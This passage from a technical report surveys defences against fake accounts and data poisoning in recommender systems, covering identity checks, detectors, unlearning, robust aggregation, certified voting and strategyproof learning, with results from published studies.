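Identity checks ask users for something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a phone number, device, payment card or passport. How well they work depends on how much it costs to get round them. At the 2019 black-market prices given earlier, 500 phone-verified Google accounts would have cost between $15 and $250. Getting past a passport check would cost an attacker far more, but the check would also turn away people who have no passport or don't want to show it. Attackers usually respond to identity checks by buying existing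 accounts or paying real people to use their own accounts.

An operator can make each account less useful to an attacker by capping what it contributes. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 162 fake co-visits to place a video beside a popular one, and one computer could have supplied them all. If the operator counts only registered users, and each user only once per pair of videos, the attacker needs 162 accounts.

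A site can use rate limits to catch activity that is too fast for a person. For example, if most people open fewer than ten pages in five minutes, the site can show a CAPTCHA to anyone who opens more. At that limit, one internet address can still produce 1,440 co-visits a day. The server that manipulated YouTube's recommendations in 2017 produced about 4,800 a day, so it would have needed four addresses to stay within the limit. Its $10 VPN offered more than 100. Software can also solve many CAPTCHAs, and attackers can pay people to solve the rest.

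Rate limits are even less effective against attacks that need few accounts. If an attack needs 500 fake profiles with 50 views each, the attacker can spread the views over a month so that each account watches fewer than two videos a day.

### Hiding exact view counts

Attackers use public view counts to work out which items they can overtake with little effort. An operator can show a range instead of the exact count, such as "2,000 to 4,000 views". In simulations of fake co-visits with items that had between 100 and 20,000 visits, showing ranges of 2,000 cut the attacker's extra exposure by about 40%. That left the attacker little better off than one who saw no counts.

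Attackers can respond to vaguer public counts by estimating popularity from other public numbers, such as reviews, or by adding some fake visits and checking whether the target appears in recommendations. Even rough estimates can work well, as they did for the larger groups of fans in the playlist study. Vaguer counts also give honest users less information.

### Searching the log for fake profiles

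The oldest detectors flag statistical oddities, such as accounts whose ratings are far from each item's average or accounts that resemble one another too closely. Classifiers learn to distinguish fake accounts from genuine ones using labelled examples. Graph methods link accounts that act on the same items and search for groups that seem to work together. One method in the survey by Wang and colleagues divides each item's history into time windows and treats the accounts active in the same window as a possible group.

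In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors on six kinds of attack, with fake accounts equal to 1% of genuine ones. Each cell of the table gives the average share of fake accounts the detector caught, then the share of genuine accounts it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | What it looks for | Films | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | Statistical oddities | 21% / 17% | 34% / 44% | 26% / 32% |
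| Catch the Black Sheep | Links to suspicious activity | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| GAGE | Groups in a graph | 40% / 25% | 83% / 5.3% | 89% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | Groups with synchronised behaviour | 59% / 10% | 81% / 17% | 65% / 7.7% |
| SemanticShield | Histories that make no sense | 100% / 0.07% | 99.4% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. On the film data, GAGE caught every bandwagon profile and none of the random ones.

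SemanticShield first uses a filter that needs little computation to pick out accounts that closely resemble another account or have an unusual number of unpopular items. A small language model then uses the titles and descriptions of the items in each history to assess whether a real person would plausibly have chosen them. Li and colleagues trained the model on simulated fake accounts, with a larger penalty for missing a fake than for flagging a genuine user. It caught at least 96% of the fakes from two kinds of attack that weren't in its training data.

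These results are impressive, but many of the simulated attackers chose filler items without regard to their meaning. An attacker who expects this detector can choose related items instead.

### Copies of real people

Attackers can also make a fake profile look natural by copying a real one. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tested fake profiles that copied a genuine user's whole history and added one to three target items. The detectors examined the embeddings that a graph-based recommender had learned for each account. The paper measured their success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake account a higher suspicion score than a random genuine one. A detector that guesses would have an AUROC of 0.5.

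On MovieLens-1M, the detectors scored between 0.94 and 1.00 against older kinds of attack and about 0.5 against the copies. They scored higher against copies on data about musical instruments (about 0.8) and on DVD ratings (0.85). Swarup and colleagues also proved that if fake and genuine accounts have the same distribution of embeddings, no detector that sees only embeddings can do better than guessing.

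A much simpler check caught most of the copies by using information in the log that the embeddings had lost. It divides the number of items that two histories share by the number that appear in either. If an attacker copies a history of 165 films and adds three, the overlap is 165/168, or 98%, which hardly ever happens by chance. Ranking accounts by their greatest overlap with any other account gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97.

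This is a good reason to check raw histories as well as embeddings, but attackers can respond by copying less exactly. The check also takes a lot of computation at scale, because a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, although some methods save work by comparing only likely matches.

### Profiles written by language models

A language model can invent a person with consistent tastes and choose items that suit those tastes. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small, now outdated model. Two detectors, one trained on labelled fakes and one trained without them, both did worse on these profiles than on those from older attacks. The fake profiles also included written reviews, but the detectors mainly examined ratings, so the test doesn't show whether the text would have revealed the accounts as fake.

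Coordinated agents were even harder to detect in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. Five detectors, including two designed to find groups, caught roughly 60% to 90% of the fake accounts from earlier attacks but only about 30% of those from AGAS. AGAS accounts change roles, which breaks up the synchronised pattern that group detectors look for. Nguyen and colleagues designed AGAS, so they had an interest in seeing the detectors fail. Their figures imply that about half of the accounts in the test were fake, and that the detectors flagged a larger share of genuine accounts than of AGAS accounts.

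Fake histories can escape detection even when they are made without a language model. Zhang and colleagues tested the AlignPoison attack against the detector Catch the Black Sheep, which had caught 77% to 95% of fakes in Li and colleagues' comparison. With its threshold set to flag 1% of genuine users, the detector caught between 0% and 1.2% of the fake ones.

When Mao and colleagues tried the same detector on IndirectAD, it never scored above 0.22 on the same scale as AUROC, so it usually rated fake profiles as less suspicious than genuine ones. An operator who knew this could reverse the ranking, but would then miss the attacks the detector was designed to catch.

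Mao and colleagues also built a detector that looks for unusual pairs of items, since every IndirectAD profile contains both the trigger and the target. It scored 0.72 when fake profiles made up 0.1% of users. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained both items, the score fell to 0.61, but the attack's hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%. Even a weak detector can be useful, because avoiding it may make an attack less effective. Halving the number of fake profiles lowered the detector's scores in every version of the test.

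### Why most flagged accounts may be genuine

Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 500 are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. It flags 450 fake accounts and 9,995 genuine ones, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts are fake.

The detector is reasonably accurate, but genuine accounts outnumber fake ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the fakes do. For half of the flagged accounts to be fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine account in 2,200. At SemanticShield's error rate on the film data, 0.07%, a platform would wrongly flag 700 genuine accounts while looking for 500 fakes. Catch the Black Sheep, at its best result against AlignPoison, would flag about 10,000 accounts, of which six would be fake.

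Experiments rarely show this problem, because they include so many fake accounts. In Swarup and colleagues' film data, about 5% of the accounts were fake, a hundred times the share in this example. Even then, the overlap check's average precision was between 0.50 and 0.57 across its tests, so roughly half the accounts near the top of its list were genuine.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the operator applies another test with the same error rates to the 10,445 flagged accounts, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The second test flags 405 fakes and about 100 genuine accounts, so 80% of the accounts flagged by both tests are fake. In practice the errors often overlap. For example, a statistical test and a language model may both flag a genuine user with very unusual tastes.

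The operator can also match its response to how confident it is that an account is fake. Mistakenly leaving 10,000 genuine accounts out of one training run harms their owners much less than closing the accounts would. An attacker also learns less from having accounts left out than from having them closed, because an account that still works gives no sign that the operator has stopped training on its activity.

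### The shortage of known fakes

Training or testing a detector requires accounts known to be fake. Researchers get them by simulating attacks. A platform has the accounts it has already caught, but these are probably the more obvious fakes, and the ones it missed are labelled as genuine. According to the survey *Attacks and detections in recommender systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), existing defences rarely deal with real, unlabelled data from working platforms.

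Simulated fakes can contain accidental clues that make a detector look more accurate than it is. Swarup and colleagues' first copied histories always had the target items at the end and timestamps at regular intervals. A detector that used a sequence model's embeddings scored above 0.999 on them. When the researchers put the target items in natural positions, the score fell to 0.90.

Detectors that need no labels avoid this dependence, but they may separate the wrong groups. In another of Swarup and colleagues' tests, 13% of the accounts were fakes of ordinary, older kinds. Their method had separated fake from real accounts fairly well with labels, but without them it divided the accounts into groups of 41% and 59% that had little relation to which ones were fake.

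An operator could get better labels by investigating a random sample of accounts, because flagged accounts don't include the fakes a detector misses. But if only one account in 2,000 is fake, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five fakes. The operator could get more examples by buying fake engagement for its own test videos, though only from sellers it could find.

### What a signature proves

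Digital signatures can also help a platform detect altered records. Suppose the woman who watched the cooking video has an app that creates a pair of linked keys. The private key stays on her phone and the operator stores the public one. When she watches the video, the phone uses the private key to compute a signature from the message that records her view. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes 40 seconds to 60 in the message, the check fails.

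If each user signs her views with a private key, an outsider or employee without that key can't add views in her name. The signatures also give the operator a reliable record of which key signed each row of data, which helps if it later needs to remove everything from one source.

A cryptographic signature on a view doesn't prove that the user enjoyed the video or even watched it. An attacker's phone can produce a valid signature for a false view. An attacker can also register 500 keys, so a key doesn't prove that its owner is a separate person. A platform could accept only keys stored in the security chips of genuine phones, which would force an attacker to obtain phones, but click farms already have them.

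### Why deleting the rows is not enough

In the example from the start of the report, one like changed the cooking video's embedding from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.53, 0.16). If the operator deletes that like from the log, the embedding stays at (0.53, 0.16), because the model has already been trained on the like. The video keeps its higher score until the model changes.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the false rows. This is the simplest form of exact unlearning, which aims to produce the same model the pipeline would have produced without the data. In *ERASE* (Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter, 2026), senior staff at European companies with millions of users said that deletions take effect only when the company next retrains its model, usually after a week or a month, and that retraining can take up to a day. A campaign that promotes something for a single weekend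 could end before the model is retrained.

Another exact method divides the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, as *Obliviate* (2026) describes. To remove one person's data, the operator retrains only the model that used it. This saves little retraining after a large attack. If 500 fake accounts are scattered at random among ten parts, every part will almost certainly contain some of them, so the operator will have to retrain all ten models.

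In the meantime, the operator can block the promoted item from recommendations. This is fast, but it punishes the item's owner, who may have had nothing to do with the attack. A competitor could buy fake likes for a rival's video to get it blocked.

### Approximate removal

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead of rebuilding it. *Curriculum Approximate Unlearning for Session-based Recommendation* (2025) describes one common approach, which reverses the training step by changing the model's parameters to increase the loss on the unwanted data. Other methods estimate the effect of removing data with influence functions, which some attackers also use to design fake profiles.

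The one-number example shows when such estimates are inaccurate. An item with five genuine ratings of 2 and ten fake ratings of 5 has the number 3.75. If the operator removes one fake rating, a simple influence estimate gives 3.672, and retraining gives 3.667. If the operator removes all ten, the estimate gives 2.97, and retraining gives 1.67. The estimate is accurate only when the removed ratings were a small part of what determined the item's number. Attackers often choose obscure items, where fake ratings make up most of the data.

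Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven approximate methods on nine recommender models. Some matched retraining in some settings, but their reliability varied a lot between datasets and models. General-purpose methods became less reliable after repeated removals, especially on models that process sequences, while methods designed for recommenders were less affected.

In one scenario from a study of repairing poisoned recommenders, fake sessions combine clicks on random items with clicks on items an attacker wants to promote. Success was measured by whether overall recommendation quality returned to the level of a retrained model. That is a weak test for promotion attacks, which often leave overall quality almost unchanged. A repaired model could pass while still recommending the promoted items too often, so an operator should also compare how often the repaired and retrained models recommend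 those items.

Speed is also a problem. According to Lubitzsch and colleagues, the methods in an earlier benchmark were only about ten times faster than retraining, but an operator that wants to remove data within a couple of minutes needs something about a thousand times faster. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) finds that the faster approximate methods tend to make recommendations worse.

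### When the operator finds only some of the fakes

Even perfect removal works only on the accounts that the operator has identified. If the operator finds four of the ten fake profiles in the example and retrains without them, the item's number falls from 3.75 to 3.33. Without any fakes, it would be 1.67. Removing 40% of the fakes therefore undoes only 20% of the damage, because the six that remain outnumber the five genuine users.

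Schoepf and Foster (2024) argue in *Potion* that retraining can fail to repair a model that attackers have trained to respond to a hidden trigger, because undetected examples teach the new model the same trigger. Retraining is the ideal solution when a person asks a company to delete their data, because the company then knows which data to remove. Instead of retraining, they use the known poisoned examples to find and weaken the parts of the model that respond to the trigger. This kind of repair lowers the model's accuracy, but their method reduced the average loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

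It is unclear whether this would work on a recommender. A hidden trigger leaves a distinctive trace in a model, but a promoted video's embedding may look like that of any moderately popular video. *MUBox* (2025) tested a range of unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that their success depended heavily on the type of poisoning. In one test, a method preserved the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 poisoned images but not when removing 5,000.

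## Can the learning method limit each user's influence?

Detectors miss some fake accounts. Robust learning limits how far any account can change the model, including accounts the operator doesn't suspect.

The simplest way to limit each user's influence is to replace an average with a median, the middle value when the reports are in order. When ten honest users report 0, as in the earlier example, an eleventh who reports 11 raises the average to 1. The median is the sixth of the eleven ordered reports, which is 0 whatever the eleventh user reports.

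The median gives less protection when honest users disagree. If five honest users report 0 and five report 1, an eleventh user can set the median to any value from 0 to 1 by reporting that value. They can't push the median outside that range, although they could do so with an average.

A median can also do worse than an average on items with few genuine ratings. For the obscure item with five genuine ratings of 2 and ten fake ratings of 5, the average is 4 but the median is 5. With only four fake ratings, the median would have stayed at 2.

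### A cap on each user's pull

A model contains many numbers, so the middle of several models needs another definition. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the users' points. The average instead minimizes the total squared distance, which is why extreme reports affect it so much.

The same choice arises in the personalised system that Farhadkhani and colleagues studied, where a penalty ties each user's model to the shared one. If the penalty is the squared distance between the two models, users pull harder on the shared model the further their own is from it. If the penalty is the distance itself, every user pulls equally hard. In the example with λ = ½, a user ten units away pulls with a force of 10 under the squared penalty and ½ under the unsquared one. With the unsquared penalty, the server can also ignore any gradient above the cap, because no honest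 device would send one.

Training works better with a smooth penalty, such as the square root of 1 + distance². This acts like a squared penalty at short distances and like an unsquared one at long distances. With this penalty, one extreme user could move the shared value to about 0.10 at most if ten other users firmly hold 0.

Farhadkhani and colleagues used handwritten digits (MNIST) to test the cap against their attack, in which the strategic user sends false gradients. The attack let the user take over the model with the squared penalty but failed with the unsquared one.

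The result is encouraging, but the honest users all labelled the digits in the same way, which is the easiest case for this defence. The test also used only one kind of attack, and a more effective one may exist. Other research has found that users can gain slightly from dishonest reports under the geometric median.

The cap also applies to accounts, not people, so an attacker can still pull harder by registering more accounts.

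### What no method can guarantee

Farhadkhani and colleagues used their equivalence theorem to turn earlier results about false gradients and models into limits on any defence against false data. Suppose that F of N users are malicious, and let D be the largest distance between the preferred models of any two honest users. A method gives a guarantee with error factor C if, once honest users have supplied enough data,

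distance from the shared model to the honest users' average ≤ C × D

This must hold with high probability and up to a tiny margin, whatever data the malicious users supply. There are two impossibility results:

- If at least half of the users are malicious, no method can give the guarantee for any C.
- With fewer malicious users, C can't be below F / (N − F).

A small example shows why half is the threshold. Suppose half of the users report 0 and half report 1. If the users who report 0 are honest, they agree perfectly, so D is zero and the method has to output 0. By the same reasoning, the method has to output 1 if the other half is honest. The reports are the same in both cases, so no method can be right in both.

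With 11 users and one malicious user, the limit on C is 1/10. Suppose ten people report 0 and one reports 1. If the person reporting 1 is malicious, the honest users all report 0, so the method must output 0. But the malicious user might instead be one of those reporting 0. The honest reports are then nine 0s and a 1, with an average of 0.1 and a D of 1. The method receives the same eleven reports in both cases, so it outputs 0 again and is wrong by 0.1.

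For a single number, the server can achieve this limit by dropping the highest and lowest of the eleven reports and averaging the other nine. The error then never exceeds a tenth of D. The median's error can be much larger. If five honest users report 0 and five report 1, their average is 0.5, but the malicious user can move the median to 0 or 1.

Disagreement among honest users helps attackers because the learning method has to accommodate sincere people with unusual preferences, and an attacker can pose as one of them. If honest users agree, anyone who reports something different stands out. Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of hate speech moderation, where genuine users will disagree about which words are abusive. People's tastes in videos also vary widely, so agreement among honest users is unlikely to protect a recommender much.

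### Using a person's own ratings to discount false data

Unlike the examples above, a recommender gets feedback on whether it correctly predicted what a person would like. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) studies recommenders that use this feedback to select which data to rely on.

Their main result covers recommenders that estimate the probability of each possible rating. They call such a recommender linear if training on honest and fake profiles together gives a weighted average of what it would learn from each group alone. If 10% of the profiles are fake, the fake group starts with a weight of 10%. As a person rates products, the recommender gives more weight to whichever group predicts those ratings better. If each rating is twice as probable under the honest data as under the fake data, the weight on the fake data falls to 0.35% after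 five ratings.

Yan and Van Roy proved that

average distortion over a person's first n predictions ≤ (1/n) × ln(1 / (1 − r))

Here r is the share of profiles that are fake. Distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The limit holds even if the manipulators work together and know every honest rating, but it assumes that the person's ratings follow the probabilities the recommender would have learned from honest data alone.

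The result also limits the typical change in a prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, to

√(ln(1 / (1 − r)) / 2n)

If 10% of profiles are fake and n = 22, the bound is 0.049, so a system that correctly predicts likes and dislikes 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time on average. Yan and Van Roy suggest that such a system could have new users rate 21 products before it recommends anything. If half of the profiles were fake, n would have to be 139 to guarantee the same minimum accuracy.

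This helps protect against general degradation but not against promotion. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they limit overall distortion and offer no guarantee for a particular product. With 10% fake profiles, the formula allows for all the distortion to fall on one product, which could change its predictions by up to 0.23. The recommender also has little basis for discounting fake profiles if an attacker makes them by copying genuine histories and adding one target item.

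The guarantee doesn't extend to nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a person's ratings from those of the most similar users. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, each honest user has rated some products and left others blank. For every honest profile, the manipulators add a copy with the blanks filled in wrongly. The copies match a new person's ratings as well as the honest profiles do, so they remain among the nearest neighbours. The typical error stays at 0.24 no matter how many products the person rates.

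Yan and Van Roy also tested three methods on Netflix ratings of 500 films, with 4,000 honest profiles. Fake profiles made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total, and each gave the same 250 films the top rating. Two probabilistic methods stayed within the theoretical limit, while the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded it. The probabilistic methods were also more accurate for people with long histories, although Yan and Van Roy describe the accuracy of all three as "reasonable but not competitive" with Netflix's own system. The test promoted half of the catalogue, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would handle an attack promoting one film.

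### Making accounts earn influence

New accounts can also start with almost no influence and gain more by being helpful. Resnick and Sami's 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describes an algorithm that works this way, the influence limiter.

The limiter works on recommendations to one person at a time. Each time another account rates an item, the limiter records how the rating changed the prediction for that person. If the person later rates the item, the limiter checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse. An account's next rating can do no more harm than the net good its earlier ratings have done, plus a small starting allowance of c/n. The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand, and c, the total damage it will accept from them.

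Suppose c is 1 and n is 1,000, and that damage is the distance between a prediction and the person's rating on a scale from 0 to 1. A new account can move a prediction by only 0.001. If that brings the prediction closer to the person's rating, the error falls by 0.001 and the account can move the next prediction by 0.002. After ten helpful ratings in a row, its allowance is above 1 and the limiter no longer restricts it. Repeating what the recommender already predicts doesn't raise the allowance, because it doesn't improve the prediction.

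Resnick and Sami proved that the total net damage from n fake accounts can't exceed a limit c, whatever ratings the accounts give and however few honest raters there are. A rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

The drawback is that the limiter mostly ignores genuine newcomers' early ratings. The information lost from each newcomer grows with the logarithm of n/c. To withstand a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, each newcomer to the example system would have to give 20 helpful ratings instead of ten. Resnick and Sami also proved that any method with the same guarantee must lose information at this rate in the worst case, because it takes many ratings to tell a knowledgeable person from a random guesser. Therefore, no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

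Because the guarantee limits only net harm, a seller's accounts could give helpful ratings to hundreds of other products, then use up their influence promoting the seller's own. The guarantee would hold, because the accounts would have done at least nearly as much good as harm, but the promotion might still succeed. The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect on the prediction, and Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker might exploit the rating's effects on later predictions.

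The limiter is also hard to scale because it keeps a separate record of each account's influence on each recipient, or on each group that receives identical recommendations. Resnick and Sami left open how to combine these records safely across recipients.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* develops a related idea for people who repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, and this guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible. Success therefore doesn't have to be measured by a single average across people who disagree. However, the protocol governs dealings between users and doesn't train a recommender.

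### Voting among many recommenders

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack up to a stated size. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presented the first certified defence against data poisoning of recommenders. PORE trains a recommender on the ratings of only a small, random group of users and has it recommend one item to each of them. It repeats this many times with different groups. Each user's final list contains the ten items recommended to them most often.

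The method works because most groups contain no fake accounts when an attacker adds only a few. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users. If an attacker adds five fake accounts, about 65% of random groups of 500 users contain none of them. With 50 fake accounts, that share falls to about 1.4%. Groups of 100 would raise it to 44%, but each recommender would have fewer ratings to learn from.

PORE's certificate for a person guarantees that at least r of the items they would have received without an attack will stay on the list, provided there are no more than e fake accounts. This holds even if the fake accounts rate unlimited items and the attacker knows every genuine rating and how the recommender works. Jia and colleagues prove the result for any underlying recommender. They estimate the votes from a sample of groups, so there is a chance, at most 0.1% in their main tests, that at least one certificate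 is wrong.

Voting reduced accuracy little, if at all, in the tests. On MovieLens-1M, the share of recommended films that matched people's held-out ratings fell from 27.0% to 26.3% with one underlying recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with another. Those tests used groups of 1,000, twice the size used for most of the certificates on that dataset.

PORE requires much more computation. It trained 100,000 recommenders by default, though only 1,000 on a dataset with ten million ratings. Training fewer gives similar recommendations but weaker certificates. A larger platform would also need more or bigger groups, because with a million users, 100,000 groups of 500 would include each person only about 50 times. The operator also needs clean ratings to calculate the certificates, which is awkward if it suspects its log already contains fake ones.

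PORE doesn't certify that a promoted item will stay off people's lists. If seven of someone's ten recommendations are certain to survive an attack, the promoted item could still take one of the other three places. Jia and colleagues left it to future work to establish a limit on how many people would see a promoted item, and nobody seems to have published one since.

### Training against worst-case changes

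Adversarial training prepares a model for harmful changes by making such changes during training. Poisoning works by moving embeddings, so the operator looks for the small change to the embeddings that would most increase the loss, then trains the model to predict well both with and without that change:

Total loss = L(Θ) + λ × L(Θ + Δ)

Here Θ is the set of embeddings, Δ is the worst change up to a chosen size, and λ is the weight of the second part. The method doesn't require knowing which accounts are fake.

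*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares APR, an established version of this method, with PamaCF, the version it introduces, which allows larger changes for users with longer embeddings. The researchers tested both on check-ins from the social network Gowalla, businesses on Yelp and news articles from the MIND dataset. The table shows how often genuine users' top 50 recommendations included the target items, as an approximate percentage of the figure for ordinary matrix factorisation under the same attack. A figure above 100% means the defence increased the targets' exposure.

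| Attack | Gowalla, APR | Gowalla, PamaCF | Yelp, APR | Yelp, PamaCF | MIND, APR | MIND, PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random profiles | 136% | 47% | 34% | 29% | 259% | 38% |
| Bandwagon profiles | 153% | 53% | 78% | 38% | 40% | 9% |
| Tang and colleagues (2020) | 106% | 32% | 64% | 29% | Not run | Not run |
| Huang and colleagues (2021) | 17% | 10% | 83% | 61% | 35% | 2% |

PamaCF reduced the targets' exposure in every test. APR was unreliable, and on the news data it more than doubled the exposure that random profiles gave the targets. Its increases on Gowalla may be due to chance, because the results varied a lot between runs.

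Recommendations also improved. On Gowalla without an attack, PamaCF's recommendations included 13.5% of the places people had visited in the held-out data, compared with 11.4% for ordinary training. This is surprising because adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate on normal images. Zhang, Cao and colleagues partly explain the result with a proof for a simplified recommender with one item. It shows that, if the changes are small enough, one further round of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one further round of ordinary training, with or without fake users. The proof compares the methods at the same point in training, so it doesn't show which is better once training ends.

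*Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) argues that adversarial training with equally large changes for every user prepares them all for the worst attack, and so may worsen recommendations for users whom no attack affects. The paper proposes adjusting the training to how vulnerable each user is.

Unlike a certificate, these results cover only the attacks tested, and none of the attackers designed their profiles to get past the defence. Jia and colleagues criticise such defences for starting a "cat-and-mouse game" in which a new attack defeats each one. Attackers can also use the same technique, as SharpAP does when it designs fake profiles to work under worst-case changes to the surrogate model.

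### Making honesty the best choice

Robust methods usually assume that most users are honest, which may be wrong on a platform where many people click to influence its recommendations. A strategyproof method prevents users from getting a result closer to what they want by misreporting their preferences.

When the method takes the median of users' reported numbers, a user can't bring the result closer to the value she wants by misreporting it. Suppose she wants the value to be 0.3 and the median is 0.6. Her honest report is already below the median, so lowering it changes nothing, and a report above 0.6 could only move the median further from 0.3. If the method took the average instead, she could pull the result closer to 0.3 by reporting a number below 0.3.

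Strategyproof methods are rare. In *Strategyproof Learning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) cite a 1970s theorem about voting on three or more options. If a voting rule involves no chance and picks any option that everyone prefers to the rest, it can be strategyproof only if one voter decides every outcome. More rules can be strategyproof when each person wants the result to be close to a preferred point, as in the median example. But in two dimensions, the only strategyproof rules that vary smoothly and treat everyone alike take a form of median separately for each coordinate.

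Taking the median of each value separately can produce a result that suits nobody. Suppose there are three hobbies, and each of three people wants a 1 for a different hobby and a 0 for the other two. The median for every hobby is 0, so the shared model would assign no interest to any of them.

Farhadkhani and colleagues designed a learning system called Licchavi around a smooth version of separate medians. The system caps each user's influence on every number in the shared model and gives less influence to users who have supplied little data. A user who fabricates records can therefore raise their influence to the cap but not beyond it.

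The researchers use a number α to measure how close a system comes to being strategyproof. When a user reports honestly, the shared model must end up at most 1 + α times as far from the user's preferred model as it would if the user told the best possible lie. For example, if α is 0.1 and the best lie leaves the shared model at a distance of 1.0 from the preferred one, honesty must leave it at a distance of no more than 1.1.

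Licchavi provably cannot guarantee this in every case. The guarantee holds when each number in a user's model can be learned separately. With very many users, it also holds approximately, with an α that depends on how their preferences are distributed.

These guarantees assume that a user wants the shared model to be as close as possible to their preferred one. A seller who only wants a product in people's top 20 has a different aim, and might gain from misreporting despite the guarantees. The definition also covers only one strategic user at a time, not 500 accounts working together. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested Licchavi on language models adapted to users' tweets, not on a recommender.

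Some dishonest ratings also help other people. Fedorova and colleagues found that campaigns for niche items leave nobody worse off in their model, and they compare the participants to public-spirited voters who misreport their preferences to benefit others. A cap on each user's influence that is strong enough to stop a seller from exaggerating could also weaken such campaigns.

### Newer recommenders and current platforms

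Recent attacks target recommenders on which these defences have been tested little or not at all. AlignPoison, the October 2026 attack by Zhang and colleagues, targets generative recommenders, which none of the tests of robust methods above included. PORE would work with a generative recommender in principle, because its proof holds for any underlying recommender, but it would require training thousands of generative models, which would be extremely expensive.

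Privacy protection during training could also help. Solanki and colleagues found in 2025 that it reduces the influence of organised groups, and some operators may adopt it for other reasons.

No large platform appears to have reported training its recommender with a median, an influence limiter, a certified defence or adversarial training. Some have described simpler limits, such as the minimum number of visits in YouTube's 2010 system and X's home-feed rule for negative reactions. These rules restrict which activity counts, but they don't guarantee a limit on what a group of accounts can achieve. Platforms have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so some may use stronger methods without saying so.
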